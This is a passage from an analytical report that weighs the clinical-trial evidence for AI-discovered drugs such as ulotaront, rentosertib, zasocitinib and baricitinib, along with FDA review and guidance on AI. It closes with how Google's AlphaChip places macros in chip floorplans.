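Ulotaront, a schizophrenia pill from Sumitomo, got further than any of these. According to MedCity News, it was the most advanced of four drugs that an AI platform discovered for a psychiatry collaboration. It acts mainly on TAAR1, a receptor that older schizophrenia drugs do not target. In 2023 Sumitomo and its partner Otsuka announced that ulotaront had missed the main goal of two Phase 3 trials, DIAMOND 1 and DIAMOND 2. DIAMOND 1 enrolled 435 adults. After six weeks, patients on the drug had improved on a standard symptom scale, but no more than patients on placebo.

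BioSpace's *Sumitomo, Otsuka’s Schizophrenia Candidate Fails Phase III Trials* reports that, according to the companies, a large placebo effect during the COVID-19 pandemic may have hidden the drug's benefit. If the pandemic raised the placebo response, it did so in both trials, so the same problem could have hidden a benefit twice. Chance alone would be an unlikely explanation, because two independent trials that each had an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit would both miss it only 4% of the time. A new trial could test the companies' explanation. If the drug does not work in schizophrenia, the earlier Phase 2 testing did not reveal this.

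The evidence on bemcentinib, a cancer drug, is weaker. IntuitionLabs says only that the drug's discovery was "associated with" computational work on targets. BergenBio tested it in patients with a particular form of lung cancer, and none of the ten with evaluable results responded. A drug that worked in a quarter of such patients would still have about a 6% chance of producing no responses in ten. The company ended development in June 2025 after a review found no financial case for continuing, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was due to the poor results and how much to finances.

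Other decisions to stop or pause a drug had little visible connection to a fault in it. Bristol Myers Squibb dropped EXS4318, an immune-system drug acquired from Exscientia, in October 2025 during a $1.5 billion cost-cutting programme. Absci stopped paying to develop its bowel-disease antibody ABS-101 and looked for a partner, although early data showed that it lasted longer in the body than older rivals. Recursion paused its cancer drug REC-4539 in May 2025, but the drug entered a new Phase 1 trial in April 2026.

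IntuitionLabs' survey, which runs to 31 July 2026, dates none of the discontinued programmes it lists to 2026. This is weak evidence that nothing failed that year, because the list omits ulotaront and companies do not always announce that they have stopped a programme.

| Candidate | Last stage | Main reason | Who decided | Catch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Phase 1 | Unspecified criteria | Sumitomo | Unexplained |
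| EXS-21546 | Early cancer trial | Narrow dose margin, after a rival's data | Exscientia | Probably |
| BEN-2293 | Phase 2a | No benefit | BenevolentAI | Yes |
| REC-994 | Phase 2 extension | No lasting benefit, possibly also money | Recursion | Yes |
| VRG50635 | Phase 1b | No benefit | Verge | Yes |
| SGR-2921 | Phase 1 | Two deaths | Schrödinger | Yes |
| Ulotaront | Phase 3 | No better than placebo | Sumitomo and Otsuka | Yes, unless the placebo explanation is right |
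| Bemcentinib | Phase 1/2 | No responses, and no financial case | BergenBio | Unclear |
| EXS4318 | Early development | Money | Bristol Myers Squibb | No |

Lack of benefit is the most common reason in the table. The sponsors had a strong incentive to continue with several of these drugs, and much of the future of both BenevolentAI and Verge depended on the drugs they gave up. Each company gave up its drug because it had set a measurable goal before the trial and the drug missed it. A missed goal in a registered trial is harder to explain away than a disappointing laboratory result.

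### What the models had scored

Ryscavage says the BEN-2293 data suggested that the molecule worked as designed but that acting on the target did not help patients. If so, the prediction that failed was the one about the target. Chemists can test in a dish within days whether a molecule blocks the Trk receptors, but only a trial in patients can show whether blocking them relieves eczema. A knowledge graph supports a proposed target with many published links between a protein and a disease, but a protein can be involved in a disease without controlling it.

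A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why a better molecule could not have solved this. If there is a 30% chance that the target matters in patients, and an independent 60% chance that the molecule acts on it well enough and safely enough, the drug has an 18% chance of working. Improving the design until the second figure is 95% raises the overall chance to 28.5%. Whatever the true numbers are, work on the molecule cannot raise the drug's chance of working above the chance that the target matters, which is 30% in this example.

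This differs from the usual form of Goodhart's law, in which heavy optimisation makes a measure unreliable. Binding strength may have remained an accurate measure of binding throughout the BEN-2293 project, but if the target was wrong, it had no connection to the patients' symptoms, however much it was optimised.

There is some doubt that BEN-2293 was the right molecule for the wrong target. To show that it was, researchers would need evidence that enough of the ointment entered the skin and blocked the receptors there, and Ryscavage cites no such measurement. Daphne Koller, who founded the drug-discovery company insitro, argues that AI has become good at making "keys" (molecules) for the wrong "locks" (targets). But Shaywitz (2026) reports in *AI in Drug R&D* that she accepts in her review of the evidence that a drug can also fail because too little of it reaches the tissue or because the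 trial was badly designed.

REC-994 was chosen using a different proxy, the appearance of cells. A compound that makes abnormal cells look more normal may be correcting the disease, or it may only be changing a feature visible in photographs. Ryscavage thinks models trained on such images learn what a disease looks like without learning what causes it. He points to a 2025 comparison in *Nature Methods*, in which none of the large models tested predicted how cells respond to an unfamiliar disturbance better than an average of the responses in the training data. Different models picked REC-994, so the result supports his general worry more than his explanation of this failure.

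In the ALS trial, researchers tested the prediction from Verge's software by measuring neurofilament, a marker of nerve damage. Both are proxies for what patients care about, which is movement and survival. But neurofilament comes from the patient's own nerve cells during treatment, so it is much closer to those outcomes than anything the software could score beforehand. Measuring it also let researchers get a result sooner than waiting to see whether patients lived longer.

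Shaywitz uses the term "predictive validity" for how well an early measurement predicts the outcome people care about. He co-authored *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a perspective led by the chemist Andreas Bender. It distinguishes drugs from ligands, which are any molecules that bind a target. Databases hold more than a million ligands with biological activity, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. Developers have plenty of data for improving models of binding but get far less feedback on models of what helps patients, because each answer may take a trial lasting years. Models therefore tend to improve fastest on the parts of the problem that caused few of the failures described here.

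### Success rates for the group

Most drugs fail, so a list of failures can't show whether AI-derived drugs fail more often than others. The usual source for that comparison is a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development* reports that 24 of the molecules in their survey had completed Phase 1 by December 2023, and 21 of those had succeeded. In Phase 2, four of ten succeeded, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

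The observed rates are 87.5% and 40%, but samples this small leave a wide range of possible underlying rates. One way to find the range is to keep every true rate *p* that satisfies

|observed rate − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *n* is the number of drugs. The right-hand side is roughly how far chance would move the observed rate in 95% of samples. For 21 out of 24, this gives a 95% interval of 69% to 96%. For four out of ten, it gives 17% to 69%.

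PitchBook, an investment-data firm, puts the usual success rate at 40% to 65% in Phase 1 and 29% in Phase 2, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. The whole Phase 1 interval for AI-derived drugs lies above the usual range, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference. Chance could explain the Phase 2 difference, because four or more out of ten drugs would succeed about a third of the time even if each had the usual 29% chance. PitchBook treats 40% as better than average and IntuitionLabs treats it as about average, but ten drugs are too few to show which is right.

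Jayanth's *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* presents the view in the BCG analysis that the benefits of AI are starting to appear in clinical trials. There is a reasonable case for this in Phase 1. Software can screen out molecules likely to break down too quickly or to hit the wrong proteins, faults that Phase 1 can expose. If the screening works, Phase 1 results should be better.

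### Objections to the Phase 1 figure

The Phase 1 result depends heavily on what counts as success. DSP-1181 had a favourable safety profile but never reached Phase 2, so it succeeded by one definition and failed by another. VRG50635's Phase 1b trial had an efficacy goal, so the drug could fail on efficacy, which most Phase 1 trials do not test. Counting just one of the 21 successes as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval to 64%, which is inside the usual range, and so remove the clear gap. Counting three as failures would lower it to 55%.

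Such judgments are harder to check because, as Niazi points out, many of the outcomes came from company disclosures rather than independent registries, so failures that companies never announced may be missing. The same bias affects conventional drugs, but historical success rates usually come from databases that follow programmes whether or not the company issues a press release.

Charlotte Deane, an Oxford professor who works on computational drug discovery, has noted that there is no agreed definition of an "AI discovered" drug, Human Progress reports. The BCG sample also includes existing drugs that AI matched to a new use. Many of these have already been through safety testing in people, so they should do well in Phase 1 whatever the AI contributed. Such drugs made up most of the AI-derived clinical pipeline before 2020. They may well be overrepresented among the 24, because drugs that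 entered the pipeline earlier had more time to complete a trial by the end of 2023.

A further objection is that AI-derived drugs often act on familiar targets. When earlier drugs have acted on the same protein, developers already know many of the side effects to expect. *AI in small-molecule drug discovery* (Jayatunga, Xie and colleagues), an earlier study of 24 AI companies, found that they often worked on well-established classes of target, although detailed information was available for only about a quarter of their programmes. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026), Bender and his co-authors argue that most AI-derived programmes use established biology, so success in Phase 1 is little evidence of whether AI can find drugs that work.

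Defenders can reply that conventional companies also concentrate on familiar targets. In Koller's figures, quoted by Shaywitz, about a quarter of drug-target pairings in the 2024 industry pipeline involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Familiar targets would explain the gap in Phase 1 only if AI companies pursued them more than conventional companies did. Nobody seems to have compared the two groups target by target.

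Accounting for the mix of diseases may make the AI-derived drugs look better. Niazi notes that AI companies' pipelines lean towards cancer, where drugs fail more often. Singhera and colleagues' figures imply that recent cancer drugs succeeded about 35% of the time in Phase 1 and 21% in Phase 2. The AI-derived drugs' results look better in both phases, at 21 out of 24 and four out of ten. But a fair comparison would require knowing how many of those drugs were for cancer, and the survey includes so few completed trials that dividing them by disease would leave very few in each group.

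PitchBook suggested that the high Phase 1 success rate "may reflect improved target selection". That could be partly true, because blocking a protein that healthy tissue needs can cause harm that appears in Phase 1. But a high Phase 1 success rate would not show that the targets matter to the disease. BEN-2293, for example, met its safety goal even though blocking its target apparently did nothing for eczema.

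### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Later work has not shown a clear improvement in Phase 2. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* (2025) concludes that AI-discovered and AI-assisted compounds progress through trials at rates similar to those of other drugs. The 2025 paper on rentosertib's Phase 2a trial, written by people with an interest in promoting AI-derived drugs, also says that such drugs have failed in Phase 2 about as often as others.

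The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that sells data and trial services to drugmakers, has published a newer comparison. Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, reports that AI-enabled programmes at small companies had a 75% Phase 1 success rate over the latest three years, well above the rate for programmes without AI at similar companies. Phase 2 success rates were about the same in both groups, and there were too few Phase 3 results to analyse. IQVIA's researchers verified that each programme had used AI instead of accepting the companies' labels, which answers one of the objections to the BCG figures. Matching companies by size also makes the comparison fairer, but the programmes were not matched by disease or target.

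Roland argues that equal success in Phase 2 is a good sign. For example, if 50 of 100 conventional drugs pass Phase 1 and 15 of those pass Phase 2, the Phase 2 success rate is 30%. If AI only helped ineffective drugs through the safety tests, 75 might pass Phase 1 and the same 15 would pass Phase 2, a rate of only 20%. If the rate stayed at 30%, 22 or 23 drugs would pass both phases, a large gain over 15.

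The argument works only if the data could show a fall in the success rate. Researchers would need nearly 300 drugs in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 20% one, and Roland describes the verified AI group as relatively small. A real decline could therefore go undetected. Most of the programmes also used AI to design a molecule for a known target, so the result is better evidence about that task than about whether software can choose the right target, which is where BEN-2293 appears to have failed.

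*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an abstract by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, gives the broadest of these counts. IntuitionLabs reports its figures as 117 drugs from 63 companies in human trials by 1 December 2025, of which 60 had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2. Dividing eight by 60 would not give a useful estimate of the Phase 2 success rate, because the figures include drugs that completed a phase without succeeding in it, and many of the remaining drugs were presumably still in trials.

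Two years earlier, Jayatunga and colleagues had counted ten drugs with Phase 2 results in a smaller pool of 75. The number of completed trials cannot fall over time, so the two surveys must have included different drugs or defined completion differently. Other trackers count more than 170 AI-derived programmes. Until researchers publish the lists behind these totals, with the AI's role and the outcome for each drug, a change in the success rate between surveys may come from a difference in which drugs were counted.

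## Clinical trials and reviews that AI-derived drugs have passed

Nearly 3,000 patients took part in the late-stage trials of zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill. For rentosertib, the lung drug whose target and structure both came from software, the published evidence of benefit comes from one trial with 71 patients. Both drugs met the main goals of these trials, but the main goal of the rentosertib trial was to assess safety.

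### Rentosertib in healthy volunteers

After the Australian microdose study, Insilico ran a Phase 1 trial in New Zealand with 78 healthy volunteers. Ren and colleagues describe two parts, totaling only 64 people. In one part, 40 volunteers took a single dose of the drug or a placebo, and the researchers raised the dose with each group, from 10 to 120 milligrams. In the other, 24 volunteers took either a placebo or 30, 60 or 120 milligrams of the drug every day for a week. Three in four received the drug, or about six people at each dose.

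The amount of the drug in the blood rose roughly in line with the dose, halved every seven to 12 hours, and did not build up over the week. A fatty meal cut the peak level by more than a third. Side effects were mild, apart from some flu-like illness. A second Phase 1 trial, in China, gave similar results.

Insilico learned from these trials which doses healthy people could take for a week. Patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis are mostly over 60, would take the drug for months or years, and may also be taking nintedanib, which can itself affect the liver. A harm that takes weeks to develop, or that appears only when the two drugs are combined, would probably not show up in healthy people after seven days.

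### Seventy-one patients over 12 weeks

In the Phase 2a trial, doctors at 22 sites in China gave patients rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks without knowing who got which. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) gives the size of each group and the number or rate of adverse events (any medical problems during treatment, whatever their cause).

| Group | Patients | Any adverse event | Serious adverse event |
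|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 13 | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 15 | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 15 | 7 |

The result that drew attention was a secondary outcome, forced vital capacity (FVC), which is the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. FVC falls as the lungs scar. In patients taking 60 mg once a day, it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (95% interval 10.9 to 185.9). In patients on placebo, it fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres (95% interval for the change −116.1 to 75.6).

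The difference between the groups was 118.7 millilitres. A rough calculation from the two published intervals gives a 95% interval for that difference of about −10 to +250 millilitres. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a drug that works far better than any on the market to, just barely, one that has no effect.

The widths of the intervals imply that changes in individual patients had a standard deviation of about 180 millilitres. With 18 patients in each group, the smallest true difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is about

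2.8 × 180 × √(2/18) ≈ 170 millilitres

In Phase 3 trials, the approved drug nintedanib reduced patients' loss of lung capacity by roughly 100 to 125 millilitres over a year. A 12-week trial of this size would usually have missed an effect as large as nintedanib's.

Insilico first announced in 2024 that lung capacity on placebo fell by an average of 62.3 millilitres, according to GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate*. The figure it later published was 20.3 millilitres, which is less favourable to the drug. Insilico Medicine (2025) mentions a separate analysis that leaves out one placebo patient and one patient on the lowest dose. Their lung capacity had differed by more than 600 millilitres between screening and the start of treatment, so their starting points were uncertain. The 2024 average may have left out the same placebo patient, which would explain the gap.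 If 16 patients lost an average of 62.3 millilitres and all 17 lost an average of 20.3, the seventeenth must have gained about 650 millilitres. Insilico hasn't confirmed this explanation.

Dropouts weaken the estimate further. Only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the top dose completed treatment, compared with 88% on placebo (Buntz, 2025, *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*). The researchers also ran an analysis that filled in missing measurements statistically, assuming that patients with missing values resembled otherwise similar patients who stayed. If the patients who left were getting worse in ways the earlier measurements didn't capture, that method would make the drug look better than it is.

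Many of the patients who left did so because of liver problems. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), an account by the hospital that led the trial, reports abnormal liver function in 14.8% of patients, which matches eight of the 54 who took rentosertib. Buntz reports that seven patients, four of whom were also taking nintedanib, stopped treatment because of liver injury or dysfunction. The problems cleared up after patients stopped the drug.

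The hospital says there were no serious safety issues, which is hard to reconcile with seven serious adverse events in the top-dose group of 18 patients. The trial paper makes a narrower claim, that serious events *related to treatment* were rare and about equally common in every group. Investigators decide whether an event is related, and in a disease this severe many serious events are unrelated to the drug. Chance could also explain the imbalance. If rentosertib had no effect on serious events, seven or more of the ten in the placebo and top-dose groups would still fall in the top-dose group about 15% of the time. But the evidence of benefit comes from the same 18 patients, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the signs of harm because the group is small while accepting the benefit as shown.

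Insilico calls the effect on lung capacity dose-dependent. Patients on 30 mg twice a day took the same daily total as those on 60 mg once a day, yet GEN reports that only the once-daily group had a meaningful improvement on a cough questionnaire. A single large dose produces a higher peak in the blood, which may explain the difference, but it could also be chance because the four groups were small.

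The blood tests are more encouraging. In the top-dose group, several proteins linked to scarring fell and an anti-inflammatory protein rose, and these changes correlated with lung capacity. This is some evidence that the drug acts on scarring in people, though its effects on kinases other than TNIK could explain the changes.

Zuojun Xu, who led the trial, said in Insilico's announcement that the groups were small and that larger studies would have to validate the findings. An earlier drug for the same disease, ziritaxestat from the Belgian company Galapagos, also looked promising in a 12-week trial with only 23 patients. Galapagos then began two Phase 3 trials with about 1,300 patients, but stopped both early after an independent committee concluded that the benefits no longer justified the risks. Ziritaxestat had not slowed the loss of lung capacity in either trial.

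### Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial

In 2024 Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told GEN that the next step would be a worldwide Phase 2b trial with about 270 patients. Insilico instead moved to a Phase 3 trial in China, where it plans to enrol about 320 patients and compare once-daily rentosertib with placebo over 52 weeks (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The first patient had received a dose by 9 September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). A separate US trial, planned for 60 patients, was due to finish collecting its main data in February 2026, but the company bases its case for Phase 3 on the Chinese results.

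If Insilico splits the 320 patients into two equal groups, and the one-year change in lung capacity has a standard deviation of about 300 millilitres, the trial will have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 95 millilitres between the groups. It could therefore detect an effect like nintedanib's, which the earlier trial could not do reliably, but it would have few extra patients to make up for dropouts.

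Even a much larger trial can give mixed results. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bristol Myers Squibb tested two doses of a rival drug, admilparant, against placebo in about 1,255 patients with the same disease. In the results, from October 2026, the lower dose significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity over a year. The higher dose also slowed it, but not by enough to rule out chance.

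Zhavoronkov has said that rentosertib would be the first drug of its kind if it outperformed the standard of care. A comparison with placebo can't directly show whether it outperforms that care. The review *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* lists three approved drugs that slow the disease: nintedanib, pirfenidone and nerandomilast. In *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, Novara, Chirulli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 trials of newer drugs and concluded that overlapping biological pathways limit what a drug aimed at a single target can do. That could favour rentosertib, which inhibits several kinases.

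The liver problems do not yet count as a catch, but they would if Insilico changed the dose, the monitoring or the choice of patients because of them. In the company's announcement, Xu mentions "risk mitigation" as a subject for the new trial but does not describe a specific change.

### Zasocitinib and GB-0895

Zasocitinib's results are much easier to interpret statistically. Takeda ran two Phase 3 trials comparing it with placebo and apremilast, an older psoriasis pill. Trials usually measure psoriasis with the Psoriasis Area and Severity Index (PASI), which combines how much skin is affected with how badly. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) gives the results after 16 weeks.

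| Treatment | PASI improved by at least 90% (trial 1, trial 2) | Completely clear skin (trial 1, trial 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | 61.3%, 51.9% | 33.4%, 25.2% |
| Apremilast | 16.8%, 15.9% | 2.9%, 4.3% |
| Placebo | 5%, 4% | 0.7%, 1.1% |

Takeda then tested zasocitinib directly against deucravacitinib (Sotyktu), the TYK2 blocker already on the market. Gardner (2026) reports in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that zasocitinib did better on every main and secondary goal. According to pharmaphorum, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% on deucravacitinib, and patients tolerated the two drugs about equally well.

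For every five patients who took zasocitinib instead of deucravacitinib, about one more ended up with clear skin. A trial with about 62 patients in each group would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Treatment effects are relatively easy to detect in psoriasis because the disease rarely clears without treatment and doctors can see the result within months.

A direct comparison is also the best available test of the design work. Both drugs block TYK2, so the molecule, rather than the choice of target, can explain why one did better. It is still hard to judge how much of that advantage came from the software. Alumis, a US company, also has a TYK2 drug, and about 65% of patients in its trials improved by at least 90%. That figure comes from week 24 and from different trials, so it doesn't show which drug is better, but it suggests that zasocitinib is one of several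 strong TYK2 drugs.

The FDA had accepted Takeda's application by mid-September 2026 and given it priority review, which shortens the agency's target time for a decision. The decision is due in March 2027.

Generate Biomedicines took GB-0895, an asthma antibody it optimised with AI, directly from Phase 1 to two Phase 3 trials, planned for about 1,600 people with severe asthma. The antibody blocks TSLP, a protein that sets off inflammation in the airways, as the approved antibody tezepelumab already does. The main advantage claimed for GB-0895 is that patients would need an injection every six months instead of every month. Each patient's treatment lasts a year, so the trials can't show before 2027 whether the drug prevents asthma attacks.

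### Baricitinib for COVID-19

The FDA has given full approval to baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, a use that AI helped to suggest. AI did not design the drug, which Eli Lilly was selling for rheumatoid arthritis before the pandemic. In early 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI searched the company's knowledge graph for approved drugs that might stop the new coronavirus from entering cells.

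The researchers concentrated on AAK1, an enzyme that helps cells take in material from outside, including some viruses. The graph contained 378 compounds that inhibit AAK1. Of these, 47 were approved medicines and six bound the enzyme tightly. Several of the six were cancer drugs with harsh side effects. The researchers chose baricitinib because patients could tolerate a dose that should inhibit AAK1, and because it calms inflammation by blocking the enzymes JAK1 and JAK2. They published the idea in *The Lancet* in February 2020.

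Doctors knew from years of using baricitinib for arthritis which doses people could take and what side effects to expect, and Lilly was already making the pills. They could therefore start with large trials in patients. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases ran the first, ACTT-2, with 1,033 people in hospital. All of them received the antiviral drug remdesivir, half with baricitinib and half with a placebo. The median time to recovery was seven days with baricitinib and eight without. Fewer patients died on baricitinib (5.1% versus 7.8%), but the difference could have been due to chance.

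In November 2020 the FDA issued an emergency use authorisation for the combination. In a declared emergency, the agency can authorise a product if it *may* be effective and its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, a lower standard than approval requires.

Larger trials followed. Lilly's COV-BARRIER trial, with 1,525 patients, missed its main goal of preventing patients from getting worse, but 8% of patients on baricitinib died, compared with 13% on placebo. RECOVERY, a British trial led from Oxford, then compared baricitinib with usual care in 8,156 patients. About 12% of those on baricitinib died, compared with about 14% of those on usual care. The benefit may have been smaller because most of these patients were already receiving other anti-inflammatory drugs. The FDA approved baricitinib for some hospital patients with COVID-19 in May 2022.

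BenevolentAI's suggestion was useful and came very early, but the trials of the drug did not test the reasoning behind it. Steroids and other drugs that suppress the immune system also reduce deaths in severe COVID-19, so baricitinib may have helped mainly by blocking JAK1 and JAK2, as it does in arthritis, with little contribution from AAK1. If so, the reasoning was partly wrong even though the drug worked. This makes no difference to patients, but it would matter to anyone using this success to judge how well the software models disease.

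### What a marketing review examines

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company has to show the FDA "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug works. Traditionally that meant two successful trials, but since 1997 the law has allowed the agency to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. The agency must also find the drug safe enough for its intended use. It weighs harms against benefits, so it may accept a risk in a drug for lung fibrosis that it would reject in one for mild eczema.

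Doctors, statisticians, toxicologists, pharmacologists and chemists at the FDA each review part of the application. The company normally hands over data on individual patients, so the statisticians can repeat its analyses and try different assumptions, for example that everyone who dropped out did badly. Inspectors may visit the factory and some of the clinics to check that records match what happened. Reviewers also negotiate the label, which sets out who should take the drug, at what dose and with what warnings. If the application falls short, the FDA sends a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company can do more work and reapply.

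Baricitinib's first application, made before AI had played any part in the drug, shows how such a review can change a product. Lilly asked to sell 2 mg and 4 mg tablets for arthritis. In 2017 the FDA declined and asked for more data on dose and safety. A year later it approved only the 2 mg dose, with a prominent warning about infections, cancer and blood clots.

Like the IND reviewers, the people who assess a marketing application judge the evidence about the drug, not the model or method used to discover it. They also generally don't require a new drug to beat the best existing one. Takeda's comparison of zasocitinib with deucravacitinib will help it sell the drug, but good results against placebo could have been enough for approval.

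### The FDA's guidance on AI

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI models that produce information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, as well as office uses, such as drafting documents, that do not affect patients or the reliability of the results.

The draft sets out seven steps. A company states the question it wants to answer and exactly what the model will do. It next assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. Then it writes a plan for showing the model can be trusted, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

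In one of the agency's examples, a company is testing a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction, and it wants a model to pick out low-risk volunteers who can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. If the model alone decides, a mistake could kill someone, so the company would need strong evidence that the model works. A model that helps measure how much liquid is in a vial poses less risk if staff also test samples from each batch.

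The guidance would not cover the programs that ranked TNIK and generated rentosertib's structure. Insilico also says it uses software called inClinico to predict and improve the drug's trial outcomes. If inClinico only helps managers decide whether to pay for a trial, regulators have little reason to examine it. If the company used such a model to decide which patients were safe to enrol, or to replace part of a placebo group, the model's errors would affect the trial evidence, and the guidance would apply in a US application.

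The guidance was still a draft in January 2026, when the FDA and the European Medicines Agency jointly published ten broad principles for AI in drug development. Neither document is binding. The FDA has also begun to assess individual tools, and in December 2025 it qualified AIM-NASH, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials for a fatty-liver disease. Companies can use it for that purpose without proving its value again in every application, and a pathologist remains responsible for the score.

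### How much evidence to demand

Insilico identified TNIK as a target at the end of 2019 and, by its own timeline, could win approval for rentosertib in September 2030 at the earliest. Getting from the target to a candidate molecule took 18 months. After that, "you're moving with the speed of traffic", Zhavoronkov told reporters (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Designing the molecule instantly would have saved less than two of the nearly 11 years, so if AI is to bring patients drugs much sooner, most of the time saved has to come from shorter trials.

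One proposal is to match the size and number of trials to how much remains uncertain about a drug. There is a sound statistical argument for it. Suppose a drug has a probability *p* of working before a trial, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. After a positive result, the probability that the drug works is

0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.025(1 − *p*))

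For a drug against a well-tested target, *p*, the probability before any trial that the drug works, might be 70%, and one positive trial raises it to about 99%. If *p* is only 5%, one positive trial raises it to about 63%, and a second independent one to about 98%. Requiring two trials for both drugs would delay the first drug's patients from getting it and add almost no certainty that it works.

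Regulators already sometimes accept earlier evidence from people in place of a new trial. The company Generate could skip Phase 2 because tezepelumab had shown that blocking TSLP helps people with asthma, and baricitinib did not need a new Phase 1 trial before hospitals used it in 2020.

Applied consistently, though, the argument implies that the most ambitious AI-derived drugs need more evidence. Rentosertib is interesting because its target came from software and nobody had tried it in this disease, but that also means its *p* before testing in patients should be low. A model's confidence can't raise *p* much until someone has shown that drugs the model scores highly succeed more often in patients, and the group results for Phase 2 don't yet show that. Somebody also has to choose *p*, and the people who know most about a new drug usually have a financial stake in it.

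The calculation also covers only whether a drug works. Evidence of its safety depends on how many people have taken it and for how long. When none of *n* patients has a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If 160 people take rentosertib in Phase 3 and none suffers a certain injury, the injury could still affect as many as one patient in 53, however confident researchers are about TNIK. A selective molecule should have fewer unexpected effects, so it is reasonable to expect a good result from a safety trial, but selectivity is a poor reason to skip the trial when patients had already left the earlier one with liver injury.

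Some of the delay has little to do with how much evidence regulators demand. Insilico plans to enrol patients from September 2026 to November 2028, more than twice as long as the year each patient spends on treatment. Its roughly 50 sites would each enrol an average of one patient every four months. Recruiting twice as fast would save more than a year without weakening the evidence, while halving the treatment period would save six months and make a slow disease harder to measure. RECOVERY enrolled its 8,156 patients for the baricitinib comparison in about 11 months. The pandemic had filled hospitals with patients, an advantage no lung-fibrosis trial will have, but RECOVERY's organisers also kept the paperwork short and collected only a few essential measurements from each patient.

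## How a machine-made chip layout gets into production

It can take years to find out whether a drug helps patients, but chip designers can learn most of what they need to know about a layout before manufacturing. Software estimates how fast signals will travel, how much power the circuit will draw and whether the wires will fit. Commercial tools take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout, according to *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021). Engineers can therefore send a bad layout back many times. It is best to do this early because repairs become very expensive once manufacturing starts.

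### What a floorplan is

Google runs its AI models on its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Each TPU has dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores. Engineers write code that describes what a block should do, and a synthesis program turns the code into a netlist, which lists the block's components and the connections between them. Some components are macros, large ready-made parts, most of which are memories. The rest are standard cells, tiny logic gates that each perform one simple operation. A TPU block has up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells.

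The floorplan sets where macros, such as memories, go on the silicon. Placing connected parts close together shortens the wires between them, which reduces signal delay and power use. But if too many wires have to cross the same small area, some must take detours. Macros also take up space that cells and wires could have used, so one badly placed memory can make every later step harder.

There are more than 10^2,500 ways to place 1,000 components on a grid with 1,000 positions, too many for any computer to try. Human designers instead adjust a layout, wait for design tools to evaluate it and adjust it again, often for months.

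### How AlphaChip places the macros

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues first described Google's method in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and gave a fuller account in *Nature* in 2021. Google named the method AlphaChip in 2024. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to good scores.

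The network's main input is a graph of the netlist. Each node represents a macro or a cluster of standard cells and records its type, width and height. The edges show how strongly the nodes are connected. Beforehand, another program groups the millions of cells into a few thousand clusters to make the graph manageable. Engineers fix the size of the block and the positions of its external connections, and the network also receives data on how much wiring the manufacturing process allows.

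AlphaChip then places one macro at a time on a grid that averaged about 30 rows and 30 columns in Google's experiments. The network gives every grid cell a probability. The software rules out any position where the macro would overlap another or push the local density above 60%, and picks from the rest. It places the largest macros first because they are the hardest to fit in later. If no legal position remains for a macro, the attempt fails. If attempts keep failing, engineers may have to enlarge the block or change its contents.

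Once all the macros are in place, a simpler program positions the clusters of standard cells. It treats connections as springs that pull clusters together, and adds a force that pushes overlapping ones apart. Only then does the network receive a score for the whole layout:

*R* = −*W* − *λC* − *γD*

*W* is the estimated wire length, *C* is congestion and *D* is density. *λ* and *γ* weight congestion and density, and both were 0.01 in the 2021 paper. Because every term is negative, layouts with short wires and little crowding get the highest reward. To estimate congestion, the program draws a simple route for every connection, calculates how much of each grid cell's wiring capacity the routes use, and averages the most crowded 10% of cells.

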